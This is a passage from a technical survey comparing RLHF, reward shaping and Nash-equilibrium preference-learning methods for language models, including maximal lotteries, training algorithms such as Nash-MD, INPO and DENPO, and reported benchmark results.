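per unit of reward. This is positive for every response worth more than the policy's current average and negative for every response worth less. The best reward is therefore R for the first kind and 0 for the second, with the cut-off at the average utility that the resulting policy delivers. One can estimate the cut-off for each prompt from a few samples of the base model. Because small errors near a sharp cut-off would flip the reward, Wang and colleagues use a smooth step in practice.

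Some of the gain in the political example comes from moving the policy further from the starting model. The KL divergence is 0.07 nats with the original reward and 1.0 with the shaped one. Keeping the original reward and setting λ to 1/3 would give the same policy as shaping. If the original reward is correct, no shaped reward can do better at the same KL divergence, because the closed-form policy for the original reward already has the highest expected reward at that divergence. Shaping makes sense when the developer wants to limit the reward's range, and so limit how much any response's odds can change.

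Wang and colleagues tested shaping with two techniques that steer a fixed model while it generates text, on 8-billion-parameter models. They chose the λ at which unshaped steering performed best before it began to exploit the reward model, and used that value for every method. Shaping gave the highest average reward in each setting. In one, the base model scored 2.76, unshaped steering 3.23 and shaped steering 3.33. GPT-4 judged the shaped responses better than or tied with the unshaped ones in about 67% of comparisons.

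Each setting in these tests used one reward function to represent one user, and Wang and colleagues leave the use of shaping during training to future work. With a mixed population of users, shaping would amplify the fitted reward's ranking, whatever it is. If that reward ranks omitting the Pell Grant above mentioning it, shaping will only move the policy toward omission faster.

### Reused data and linked pairs

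The guarantee for matched distributions applies to comparisons drawn from the current reference policy. This condition fails when a developer reuses the first round's comparisons in a second round of training, because μ still describes the old reference policy. It also fails when a developer buys comparisons of other companies' models. How often real pipelines meet the condition is an empirical question, but the B in Oko and colleagues' bound shows that moderate departures from it need not be disastrous.

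Even with fresh data, training moves the policy away from the responses people compared. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyses the resulting error through the density ratio between the trained policy's responses and the reward model's training data. Matching μ to π_ref does not prevent this shift, and may even make excellent responses that the model rarely gives harder to discover, because people almost never compare them.

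Matching each response's frequency is also not enough if the choice of one response in a pair depends on the other. In the chain of responses from the last section, nearly all comparisons were between neighbours, and the fitted reward rose as welfare fell. If the first five responses were compared with each other equally often, their average win rates against the other four would be about 56%, 54%, 50%, 47% and 43%, which is the correct order. Drawing the two responses in each pair independently therefore prevents this failure, but comparing each new draft with the previous one does not. Independent draws also don't solve the problem of near-duplicates, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also lists among Borda's weaknesses.

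Under good conditions, with no KL limit and independent draws, RLHF also comes within a constant factor of the best achievable welfare. At β = 4.6, its worst-case distortion is between 3.15 and 4.69, so it guarantees somewhere between 21% and 32% of that welfare, compared with 43% for Nash learning.

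## The case for choosing policies by how they fare against other policies

Nash learning reaches that 43% without scoring responses. It evaluates a policy by how often people prefer its responses to those of other policies. The argument for this is easiest to see when no ranking of the responses matches majority preferences.

### A cycle that no ranking can fit

Suppose people choose without noise and rank three responses like this:

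| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | a | b | c |
| 35% | b | c | a |
| 25% | c | a | b |
| 5% | c | b | a |

Then a beats b 60% of the time, b beats c 70% of the time, and c beats a 65% of the time. The majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent. Whichever response the developer picks, at least 60% of people prefer the same alternative.

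A scalar reward has to rank some response highest. If annotators see the three responses equally often, b has a Borda score of 53%, and a and c have 48% each. Without a KL limit, RLHF therefore always returns b, although 60% of people prefer a to b.

The developer could instead choose a probability distribution over the responses. Write M(y, y') for the margin P(y beats y') − P(y' beats y), so that M(a, b) = 0.2, M(b, c) = 0.4 and M(c, a) = 0.3. We want probabilities p that break even against each response:

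- against a: 0.3 · p(c) = 0.2 · p(b)
- against b: 0.2 · p(a) = 0.4 · p(c)
- against c: 0.4 · p(b) = 0.3 · p(a)

So p(a) is twice p(c), and p(b) is one and a half times p(c). Since the three must sum to one, they are 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9. To check, compute how often the distribution wins against a rival that always gives the same response:

| Rival always gives | How often the distribution wins |
|---|---|
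| a | 4/9 × 0.50 + 3/9 × 0.40 + 2/9 × 0.65 = 0.50 |
| b | 4/9 × 0.60 + 3/9 × 0.50 + 2/9 × 0.30 = 0.50 |
| c | 4/9 × 0.35 + 3/9 × 0.70 + 2/9 × 0.50 = 0.50 |

A rival that mixes responses gets an average of these results, which is again one half. No rival does better, so this distribution is a maximal lottery.

### Why such a lottery always exists

A maximal lottery solves a game between two players. Each picks a distribution over responses, and the first player's payoff is the average margin between a response drawn from p and one drawn from q:

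max over p, min over q, of Σ_y Σ_y' p(y) · q(y') · M(y, y')

One player's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. Let v be the largest average margin that the first player can guarantee. The game is symmetric, so the second player can also guarantee v, which limits the first player to at most −v. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that the largest margin the first player can guarantee equals the smallest margin to which the second player can limit the first. So v = −v, which means v = 0. Some distribution therefore at least breaks even on average against every rival, whatever the win rates are.

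*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that linear programming can find a maximal lottery in time polynomial in the number of responses. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), all but a negligible set of populations have only one maximal lottery.

Kreweras described maximal lotteries in 1965, and Fishburn proposed them independently in 1984 and studied them in more detail. Economists, mathematicians and computer scientists have since rediscovered them several times. Halpern and colleagues mention one rediscovery, under the name "von Neumann winner", in work on contextual dueling bandits. In these learning problems, a system repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins.

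Oddly, a response can lose probability in the lottery by winning more votes. In a three-way cycle, each response gets probability in proportion to the margin between the other two. If a's win rate against b rose from 60% to 70%, a's probability would fall from 44% to 36%, and c's would rise from 22% to 36%. A rival policy that always gives a would now do better against b, so the lottery has to give more probability to c, the only response that beats a.

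### Nash learning

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same idea to language models. According to the preference model, the win rate of one policy against another is

P(π beats π') = Σ_y Σ_y' π(y) · π'(y') · P(y beats y')

averaged over prompts, and the aim is the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

π* = argmax over π of min over π' of P(π beats π')

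When both players use π*, neither can gain by changing policy alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. For a single prompt with no KL limit, π* is a maximal lottery. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first considering this aim for learning from human feedback, before Munos and colleagues added a KL penalty.

The penalty applies to both players, so the payoff becomes

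P(π beats π') − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ · KL(π' ‖ π_ref)

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) attributes this to the KL terms, which make the payoff strictly concave in π and strictly convex in π' and so rule out ties between different policies. Game theorists call the solution a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often but not always.

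The equilibrium also has a familiar form. If the opponent's policy stays fixed at π*, finding the best reply is an ordinary RLHF problem in which the reward for y is its win rate against π*. The closed form for RLHF then gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats π*)/λ) / Z

IPO has the same formula with μ in place of π* inside the exponential. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, point out that IPO plays against an opponent fixed in advance, so it offers no guarantee against stronger ones. In the cycle, with μ and π_ref both uniform, the three methods give these probabilities for a, b and c:

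| λ | RLHF and DPO | IPO | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11%, 79%, 11% | 27%, 45%, 27% | 34%, 40%, 26% |
| 0.01 | 0%, 100%, 0% | 1%, 99%, 1% | 43%, 35%, 22% |
| Approaching 0 | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0%, 100%, 0% | 44%, 33%, 22% |

As the penalty weakens, IPO keeps shifting probability to b, because b's win rate against μ never changes. Under Nash learning, a becomes a better reply as the policy puts more probability on b, which stops the shift.

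### The welfare guarantee

Gölz and colleagues give a short proof that Nash learning's distortion never exceeds T/C. In the proof, both players must choose policies whose KL divergence from π_ref is at most a fixed limit τ.

Let π_N be the equilibrium policy and π* now stand for the permitted policy with the highest average welfare. The game is symmetric, so π_N wins at least half the time against every permitted policy. One of those policies is π*. Therefore

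P(π_N beats π*) − 1/2 ≥ 0

By the linearisation lemma, P(y beats y') − 1/2 is at most T · W(y) − C · W(y'). Draw y from π_N and y' from π*, and average. The bound is linear in welfare, so it becomes T · W(π_N) − C · W(π*), which therefore cannot be negative. Rearranging gives

W(π*)/W(π_N) ≤ T/C

At β = 4.6, this is the guarantee of 43%. The developer does not need to know which policy is best for welfare, as long as that policy is among the opponents. The earlier ceilings for RLHF are higher because a Borda score compares responses only through their results against μ, so each proof had to bound the welfare loss twice.

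Training finds the equilibrium only approximately, but the argument tolerates small errors. If the best permitted rival beats a policy π with probability 1/2 + ε, the same steps give

W(π) ≥ (C · W(π*) − ε)/T

At β = 4.6, an ε of 0.01 lowers the guaranteed welfare by less than 0.01. Cai and colleagues describe the duality gap as a certificate of how close a policy is to equilibrium. Without a KL penalty, the gap is 2ε. Computing it requires finding the strongest rival policy, which is itself a training problem.

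### Why μ and π_ref drop out

The proof does not use the comparison distribution μ. Unlike a reward model, an ideal preference model makes a separate prediction for each pair, and the best prediction for a pair is its true win rate, however rare the pair is.

In the β = 6 example with a KL limit, RLHF moved the policy towards b. Nash learning instead produces a policy that always gives a, because a wins most direct comparisons with b. This policy's average welfare is 0.165, against 0.01 for RLHF, and no permitted policy does noticeably better.

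With limited data, μ matters again. The error term in Gölz and colleagues' guarantee grows as the rarest response becomes rarer. In this example, only about 50 of 100,000 comparisons of different responses would be between a and b, though that is enough to show which wins. A language model has too many possible responses for every pair to appear in the data, so the preference model must generalise. Munos and colleagues concede that a learned preference model can then depend on μ, though they expect it to depend on μ much less than a reward model does. They see a practical benefit when training runs over several rounds, because the developer can extend the old preference model with new data but would have to relearn a reward model completely.

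The guarantee does not depend on the reference policy either, but for a different reason. The reference policy determines which policies are permitted, and this restriction applies equally to π_N, its opponents and the best policy π*. The proof assumes only that the set of permitted policies is closed and convex, so the guarantee also holds for other measures of distance from π_ref, such as the χ² divergence.

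This makes the guarantee relative. In the β = 6 example, c has an average welfare of 0.99 but lies outside the KL limit, so a method that achieves 0.165 counts as nearly perfect. If the developer sets a penalty weight λ instead of a limit, the comparison is with the best policy whose KL divergence from π_ref is no larger than the trained policy's. A heavy penalty keeps the trained policy close to π_ref, so the comparison includes only policies that are also close to it. Gölz and colleagues decline to define distortion this way for all methods, because a method that always returned π_ref would then have a perfect score.

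### Strong preferences still count for too little

Nash learning keeps every win rate, but win rates barely reflect how much people care. In the earlier population, 18% of people value a at 1 and 82% value b at 0.1. Nash learning chooses b, as RLHF does, so it can also leave people worse off on average than they were before training.

When there are only two responses, Nash learning with a KL penalty returns exactly the same policy as IPO. In the Pell Grant example, it therefore moves towards omitting the grant, though less strongly than RLHF does.

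Defenders can reply that no method can guarantee more from pooled comparisons, and that guessing in favour of minorities would do as much harm in other populations. Gölz and colleagues call 2.34 "a quite reasonable worst-case guarantee". Cai and colleagues go further and treat non-domination as the goal itself, so that an aligned policy is one that no rival systematically beats, whatever people's unobserved utilities are. On that view, the Pell Grant result is not a failure. Anyone who thinks the poorer students' larger stake should count will find the view hard to accept. The welfare theorem does not support it either, because the theorem assumes that average welfare is what matters.

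### Answers by lottery

In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) object that a randomised policy is undesirable where consistency and reliability matter. A patient who asks the same question twice might get two different recommendations.

Language models already sample their answers, so randomness is not new to their users. There is also an old argument that a lottery is the fair response to a preference cycle. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* quotes a defence of maximal lotteries according to which "nothing could be fairer", although one would first have to consult the public and perhaps educate it.

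However, the lottery breaks even only before the draw. Once it has returned c, 70% of people would rather have had b. In the cycle above, if we take the largest majority preferring another response for each response the lottery might draw, the average over draws is 64%. Always giving b leaves 60% preferring a. A developer who cares about how people feel about the answer they received therefore has a reason to choose b.

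Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy, which chooses randomly among responses, reflects the diversity of preferences and is more stable than the RLHF policy. In their example with three responses, each of three groups has a firm preference on one pair and is indifferent on the others, and the majority preferences form a cycle. RLHF always gives the first response if one group is slightly smaller than the other two, but always gives the second if that group is slightly larger. The Nash policy gives each response with probability close to one third in both cases.

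That stability comes from the cycle. When there are only two responses and no KL penalty, the Nash policy switches completely from one to the other as support passes 50%, just as RLHF does. The argument's importance therefore depends on how often real preferences form cycles, which a later section covers.

### Duplicates and near-duplicates

Adding an exact copy of a response does not change the probabilities that a maximal lottery gives the other responses. If the developer adds a second copy of a to the cycle, a and its copy share a's 4/9, and b and c keep their 3/9 and 2/9. Under RLHF with uniform draws, adding the same copy raises c's Borda score to 52.5% and lowers b's to 50%, so the trained policy switches from b to c even though no one's preferences have changed.

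*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* lists this property among four that maximal lotteries satisfy. The second is Condorcet consistency. The third is that if two separate populations lead to the same lottery, so does their union. The fourth is that a lottery that is maximal in each of two sets of responses is also maximal when the sets are combined. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes maximal lotteries as the first method shown to be independent of both clones and irrelevant alternatives.

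Language models rarely produce exact copies, though, and a paraphrase can change the lottery. Suppose b beats a 50.05% of the time, so the lottery always gives b. Suppose there is then a rewording of a that people like very slightly more, so that it beats both a and b 50.05% of the time. The lottery switches entirely to the rewording, and the substance of the answer changes from b's to a's. This can happen however similar the rewording is to a, if a and b are close enough to a tie. A KL penalty makes the switch less abrupt.

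Other voting rules have similar trouble. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) finds that instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs, two well-known rules with guarantees for perfect clones, generally lose those guarantees for approximate clones, although they often handle approximate clones well in real elections. It is still unknown whether any sensible rule can do better. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) gives a partial result for lotteries that guard against uncertainty about the win rates. Adding weaker clones does not affect these lotteries. A weaker clone is an option that is indistinguishable from an existing one or strictly worse, such as an old checkpoint of a model. The result does not cover the rewording above, because the rewording was slightly better than the original.

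### What changing the payoff can achieve

In Nash learning, each player's payoff is its win rate, but a designer could use another function Ψ of the win rate. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) work out which functions preserve which properties, assuming that no two responses tie.

A response that beats every other by majority is a Condorcet winner. Shi and colleagues prove that the game always selects it exactly when Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(1/2) for every t above one half and less than Ψ(1/2) for every t below one half. If we treat a flawed preference model as a distorted version of the true win rates, the model can be wrong about every margin and still lead to the Condorcet winner, provided it gets every majority right and predicts one half when a response is compared with itself.

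When there is a cycle, the natural requirement is that the policy uses only the *Smith set*, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat everything outside it. For functions continuous at one half, this also requires

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2)

For a preference model, the condition means that the predicted probabilities that a beats b and that b beats a must sum to one. A model that predicts 60% for the first and 45% for the second would violate it. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use do not guarantee that the condition holds.

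Plain win rates and log-odds both satisfy the condition, and log-odds recover the standard RLHF objective if a single Bradley–Terry model fits the population. In the cycle above, log-odds would change the lottery from 44%, 33% and 22% to 45%, 33% and 22%. A payoff based only on which response wins the majority also keeps to the Smith set, and it gives each response one third. But the welfare proof relies on the win rates themselves, so it does not cover log-odds or the majority payoff.

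The same theorems show that this approach can ignore a large minority. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, that response is a Condorcet winner and the policy always gives it. Shi and colleagues cite an argument by Xiao and colleagues that ignoring the other 49% is unwise and that the policy should match people's preferences, here by giving the two responses 51% and 49% of the time. They then ask whether any payoff would make such a policy the game's only equilibrium.

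They prove that no payoff works in general if the payoff for two different responses is a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities and the payoff for a response against itself is a constant. Under a Bradley–Terry model, win rates determine these ratios, so no smooth Ψ can work. A suitable payoff exists if it can depend on the number of possible responses, but for a language model that number is enormous and unknown.

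A KL penalty leaves some probability on the response the minority prefers, but the amount depends on λ and π_ref. With two responses and a uniform π_ref, matching a 51% majority requires a λ of about 0.25, while matching a 90% majority requires about 0.18, so no single λ matches both. RLHF is more flexible in this respect, since Xiao and colleagues match preferences by slightly modifying its objective. Whether a policy should represent people in proportion to their numbers is a separate question from how well it serves them on average, and is better discussed with the case against a single policy for everyone.

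### Letting one policy answer another

Pásztor and colleagues keep the pairwise preference model but let the players move in turn. In Stackelberg learning from human feedback, a policy called the Leader gives a response y. A second policy, the Follower, sees y and replies with a response y' that people should prefer to it. The Leader anticipates this and maximises

min over ω of E[P(y beats y')], with y drawn from π and y' from ω(· | y)

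where ω is the Follower's policy. Each policy can have its own KL penalty, and if both penalties are positive the solution is unique. Without penalties, there is always a solution in which neither policy randomises. The Follower sees the actual response, so the Leader gains nothing by being unpredictable.

In the cycle, the Follower replies to a with c, to b with a, and to c with b. The Leader then wins 35% of the time with a, 40% with b and 30% with c, so it always gives b. In general, the Leader picks the response whose worst defeat is narrowest, which voting theorists call the minimax rule. Choosing a single response meets the objection to lotteries, but Gölz and colleagues' proof applies only to a policy that wins at least half the time against the best policy, and the Leader may win much less than half.

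The Leader can even choose a Condorcet loser. If we add a response d that loses to a, b and c by 45% to 55% each, the Leader always gives d, because d's worst result is 45%, which is better than b's 40%. Nash learning never gives d, because d is outside the Smith set.

Pásztor and colleagues claim that their Leader and Follower policies help most when a user can ask again. Developers train on the preferences of a whole population, but each answer goes to one person. Suppose the preferences of three equal groups form a cycle over three responses, and a user keeps asking until their favourite appears. Independent draws from the Nash policy produce it within two attempts 56% of the time and within three attempts 70%. If the Leader answers first and the Follower then improves on each previous answer, the figures are 67% and 100%, because the Follower moves around the cycle without repeating a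 response.

A policy that drew answers at random but never repeated one would do equally well in this example. The Follower's advantage is that it learns which other answer to try next, and learning this is harder when there are millions of possible responses and most are bad. Pásztor and colleagues also argue that the Follower has an easier learning task than a player in the Nash game, since it only has to improve on a response it is given.

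But the Follower learns what the population prefers and receives no information about the person asking. Where those preferences contain no cycle, asking again may not help. In the Pell Grant example, the Leader omits the grant, and the Follower's best reply is to omit it too, since mentioning it would win only 41.5% of comparisons. A student from a poor family could repeatedly ask for a better answer and never be told about the grant.

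## Algorithms for training toward the equilibrium, and their results

A developer can solve for the Nash equilibrium by hand when there are only three possible responses. A language model can give far too many responses for that, so developers start from the reference policy π_ref and approach the equilibrium in small steps. Most of the algorithms build on *mirror descent*, which updates a policy by multiplying each probability by a factor and then rescaling the probabilities to sum to one.

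### One update, step by step

Let π_t be the policy after t updates. A basic update goes like this:

1. Sample responses from π_t.
2. Estimate each response's score s_t(y), which is its win rate against the current opponent, by comparing it with some of the opponent's responses. In self-play, the opponent is π_t itself.
3. Multiply each response's probability by exp(η · s_t(y)), where η is the step size.
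4. Pull the result towards π_ref, more strongly when the penalty weight λ is larger.

As a formula, this is

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y)^(1−ηλ) · π_ref(y)^(ηλ) · exp(η · s_t(y)) / Z

Setting π_{t+1} = π_t in the update and solving gives π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(s(y)/λ)/Z. This is the formula for the equilibrium with a KL penalty, so the policy can stop changing under self-play only at that equilibrium.

Take the cycle from the last section, in which a beats b 60% of the time, b beats c 70% and c beats a 65%. With a uniform π_ref, λ = 0.1 and η = 5, self-play gives:

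| Round | Scores of a, b and c | Policy after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.3%, 53.3%, 48.3% | 30%, 39%, 30% |
| 2 | 49.3%, 53.0%, 46.7% | 31%, 42%, 27% |
| 3 | 50.1%, 52.3%, 46.2% | 33%, 42%, 25% |
| Equilibrium | 50.2%, 51.7%, 47.2% | 34%, 40%, 26% |

Within a round, these scores are used in the same way as the scalar reward in RLHF. But they change between rounds even though nobody's preferences change. As b becomes more common, a's score rises because a beats b, and c's score falls because b beats c. RLHF would keep using the ordering from round 1.

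### Why the last policy may not converge

Without the pull towards π_ref, self-play never gets closer to the maximal lottery in this cycle. To see why, write π* for the lottery and measure the distance by KL(π* ‖ π_t). One update changes it by

−η · Σ_y π*(y) · s_t(y) + log Σ_y π_t(y) · exp(η · s_t(y))

The lottery wins exactly half the time against every policy here, so the first term is −η/2. The second term is at least η times the average score of π_t against itself, which is also one half. The distance therefore never falls, and it grows unless all three scores are equal, so the policy spirals outwards around the lottery.

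The average of all the policies along the way still converges. If a rival's KL divergence from the starting policy is K, the standard analysis of this update shows that, with a suitable step size, the rival beats the average of T policies with probability at most

1/2 + √(K/(2T))

To use this guarantee, a developer has to store every policy and pick one at random for each answer, which is expensive for a large model. The guarantee is also weak over short runs. With three rounds, as in some of the experiments below, it doesn't cover rival policies more than 1.5 nats from the starting policy.

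Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD so that the last policy converges. Its opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and π_ref, with probabilities proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ηλ) · π_ref(y)^(ηλ). The update is otherwise the same. They prove that

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηλ) · KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η²

where π* is now the equilibrium with the KL penalty. The pull removes a share ηλ of the remaining distance at each step, and the finite step size adds back at most 2η². If η shrinks at the right rate, the distance after T updates is at most 8/(λ²(T+1)). Self-play with the same pull can also converge, but the known guarantee for it depends on the probability of the rarest response under π_ref, which for a language model is practically zero.

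At λ = 0.1, the Nash-MD bound guarantees a policy within 0.1 nats of the equilibrium after about 8,000 exact updates. At λ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used for their language models, it guarantees only 12.5 nats after 10,000 exact updates.

### From the formula to a training loss

A language model's parameters tie its probabilities together, so a developer can't set each one by formula. Munos and colleagues use a policy gradient instead. They draw a response y from the current policy and a rival y' from the opponent, then adjust the parameters to make y more or less likely in proportion to

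P(y beats y') − 1/2 − λ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

A single rival gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the win rate. The convergence proof does not cover this practical version, which takes one gradient step where the theory solves each update completely, and sets the mixture weight separately from λ.

Self-play preference optimisation (SPO), from *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), needs no separate opponent. It draws several responses from one policy and rewards each by the share of the others it beats. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) notes that SPO's guarantee applies to the uniform mixture of its policies.

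Other methods turn the update into a regression. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, show that many of them differ mainly in their opponents and loss functions. Leaving out the pull, the logarithm of the update is

log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η · s_t(y) − log Z

The term log Z is hard to compute because it requires a sum over every possible response. SPPO, a different method from SPO, replaces log Z with η/2 and fits the left-hand side with a squared loss. This approximation is good for small steps because a policy wins half the time against itself.

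Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) subtracts the equation for one response from the equation for another, so log Z cancels. It also doesn't need to estimate win rates. If both responses come from π_t, it is enough to train the winner's log ratio towards a value η/2 above the loser's in every labelled pair. Suppose π_t gives two responses equally often and a beats b 70% of the time. The target for a's log ratio minus b's is η/2 in 70% of the labels and −η/2 in the other 30%. These targets average 0.2η, which is the difference the update requires. INPO also includes the pull towards π_ref.

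Direct Nash optimisation (DNO) uses DPO's logistic loss, but replaces π_ref with the current policy and uses new comparisons in each round. Its implementation is much like running DPO repeatedly.

### Steadier steps and harder opponents

Extragradient methods counter the spiralling by taking a trial step, computing the scores against the resulting policy, then going back and taking the real step with those scores. Each update needs two rounds of preference evaluations. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* proves that the last policy converges when the game is *strongly monotone*, which any positive λ ensures in ordinary Nash learning. The error then shrinks by a constant factor per step if the win rates are exact. Without a penalty, the guarantee covers only the average policy.

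Another problem is that the penalty itself moves the equilibrium away from the maximal lottery. Proximal-point methods, such as COMAL and magnetic preference optimisation (MPO), address this by solving the penalised game, making the solution the new reference policy, and solving again. In the cycle at λ = 0.1, the maximal lottery's KL divergence from the policy falls from 0.038 nats at the start to 0.021 after the first solution and 0.013 after the second.

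Wu and colleagues' method, MNPO, uses several opponents at once. Its main version trains against a weighted mix of earlier policies, so each update depends less on the quirks of the latest one. A second version gives each player its own reward model. The proof that the average converges requires all players to share the same preferences, so it does not extend to this version.

None of these changes helps if the policy never samples an excellent response. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a game in which INPO needs a number of samples that grows like exp(1/(4λ)). This exponential is about 12 at λ = 0.1 and about 70 billion at λ = 0.01. The paper's remedy, ENPO, adds a second policy that searches for opponents against which the current policy's performance is most uncertain, given the comparisons so far. It also adds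 a term that keeps each new policy close to the previous one.

ENPO provably avoids the exponential factor, but the number of comparisons its theoretical version needs in round t grows as t³, which is on the order of a million in round 100. Nan and colleagues therefore use a less demanding approximation, DENPO, to train language models.

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases where the preference model may be wrong. It chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over every rival policy and every table of win rates within a KL budget ρ of the estimated table. Reversing a 52% majority uses very little of the budget, while reversing an 80% majority uses a lot, so the policy avoids relying on narrow majorities.

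This problem is intractable to solve exactly in general, so the algorithm solves an approximation with four players, which control the policy, its rival, the win rates and the penalty for changing them. When all the responses can be listed, the average policy provably comes close to the best robust policy.

The table below gives the main differences. For SPPO, DNO, INPO, COMAL and MPO, the last column follows the classification by Cai and colleagues.

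| Method | Opponent or source of scores | What converges in theory |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Mixture of the current policy and π_ref | Last policy |
| SPO, SPPO, DNO | Current policy | Average policy |
| INPO | Current policy, with a pull towards π_ref | Last policy |
| Extragradient | Trial version of the next policy | Last policy if λ > 0, otherwise the average |
| COMAL, MPO | Current policy, with a reference that moves | Last policy |
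| MNPO | Weighted mix of past policies | Average policy, if preferences are shared |
| ENPO | Current policy, plus a search for informative opponents | Average policy, or the best one found |
| Robust Nash alignment | Trained rival and worst-case win rates | Average policy |

### The 2023 summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues reported the best-known result for Nash learning, a 59.8% win rate over RLHF. They trained a T5 model to summarise posts, using a preference model with 3 billion parameters fitted to about 93,000 human comparisons. The RLHF baseline used a reward model of the same size. PaLM 2 Large, then one of Google's strongest language models, picked the better summary in 2,000 comparisons for each pair of policies.

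The figure belongs to the best of six mixture weights. A weight of 0 means self-play and a weight of 1 means always playing against π_ref:

| Weight on π_ref in the opponent | Win rate over RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (always π_ref) | 14.8% |

The sampling error is at most 2.3 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the best result. The policy that achieved it also beat the other 12 in the comparison. But RLHF did better than four of these eight policies. Munos and colleagues write that they did not aim to show that either approach is better and did not tune the methods heavily. The preference model was also slightly more accurate than the reward model on test comparisons (about 78% against 76%), which may explain part of the gain.

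The win rate also depended on the judge. The self-play policy beat RLHF 74% of the time under the preference model used in its training, with an adjustment for the KL penalty, but only 49% of the time under PaLM 2. Some of that gap is expected because RLHF was trained against a different model, but it still shows that a win rate under the training model can be a poor predictor of the win rate under an outside judge.

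### Newer results

The 2023 experiment used models that are now very old. Wu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, over three rounds. GPT-5-mini judged the results on two benchmarks of open-ended instructions, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which compare a model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
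|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2% | 45.0% |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| MNPO | 57.3% | 52.3% |

MNPO leads INPO by 1.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, but the benchmark has 805 prompts, so sampling error alone could be about that large. Its 4.2-point lead on Arena-Hard is more convincing. MNPO also scored 3.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition on which the other methods in the table scored zero, but that is a difference of one problem out of thirty.

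Nan and colleagues ran each method three times, which makes it easier to tell a real difference from luck. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's model with 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their baseline XPO is a version of DPO that adds exploration but assumes a scalar reward. The larger step in the table is eight times the default, with a quarter of the KL weight:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
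|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.8% | 36.4% |
| XPO | 47.1% | 45.3% |
| INPO, default step | 53.7% | 50.8% |
| INPO, larger step | 30.2% | 17.7% |
| DENPO, default step | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| DENPO, larger step | 58.3% | 55.1% |

At the default step size, DENPO is no better than INPO. Its advantage is that it tolerates larger steps, which leave INPO worse than the model it started from. INPO's default run improved the model a lot even though it used λ = 0.0025, where the worst-case exponential is extremely large. The game in the proof is therefore a poor guide to this kind of training.

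There is less evidence for the robust methods. Ahmed and colleagues first tested them on 60 artificial games in which one of the three majorities was between 51.5% and 54%. With a budget of ρ = 0.2, robust training closed 96% of the gap between the ordinary Nash policy's worst case and the best possible worst case. Policies trained with a larger budget, ρ = 0.4, did worse on average than the ordinary Nash policy when the true error was small.

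Ahmed and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise posts and compared it with Nash-MD. Across two budgets, three outside model judges preferred the robust version 49% to 73% of the time, but they disagreed about which budget was better. The test had no RLHF baseline, and the researchers state that none of their experiments verifies the theoretical guarantee.

The risk-sensitive method in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* gives extra weight to a response's worst results against its opponents. In the paper's safety tests, a policy won only if its answer was both preferred and safer. On the hardest eighth of a random set of prompts, the best risk-sensitive policy won 37% of the time, against 27% for the same algorithm without the extra weight. The size of this gain is very uncertain because the figures come from 100 samples, with spreads of 10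 to 12 points. The ordinary versions of extragradient and Nash-MD won 28% and 23% of the time, a difference too small to show whether extragradient's theoretical advantage helps in practice.

### What training costs

Most of the extra computation goes into generating and comparing new responses. INPO sampled eight responses for each of 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds, or 480,000 in total. XPO sampled twice as many. DENPO needed two responses per prompt and four more for comparison, but it also updated an adversary in each round. Nan and colleagues ran these experiments on a single machine with eight H100 processors, a modest setup by current standards.

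The experiments rely on learned models for feedback because asking people to compare so many new responses would cost far more. The theory, however, describes the preferences of a population.

### Does the equilibrium explain the gains?

Nash methods usually train on fresh responses from the current policy, while ordinary DPO uses a fixed dataset. Fresh data might improve the model whatever the target is. A clean test would compare two methods that use the same fresh responses and preference model and differ only in their target.

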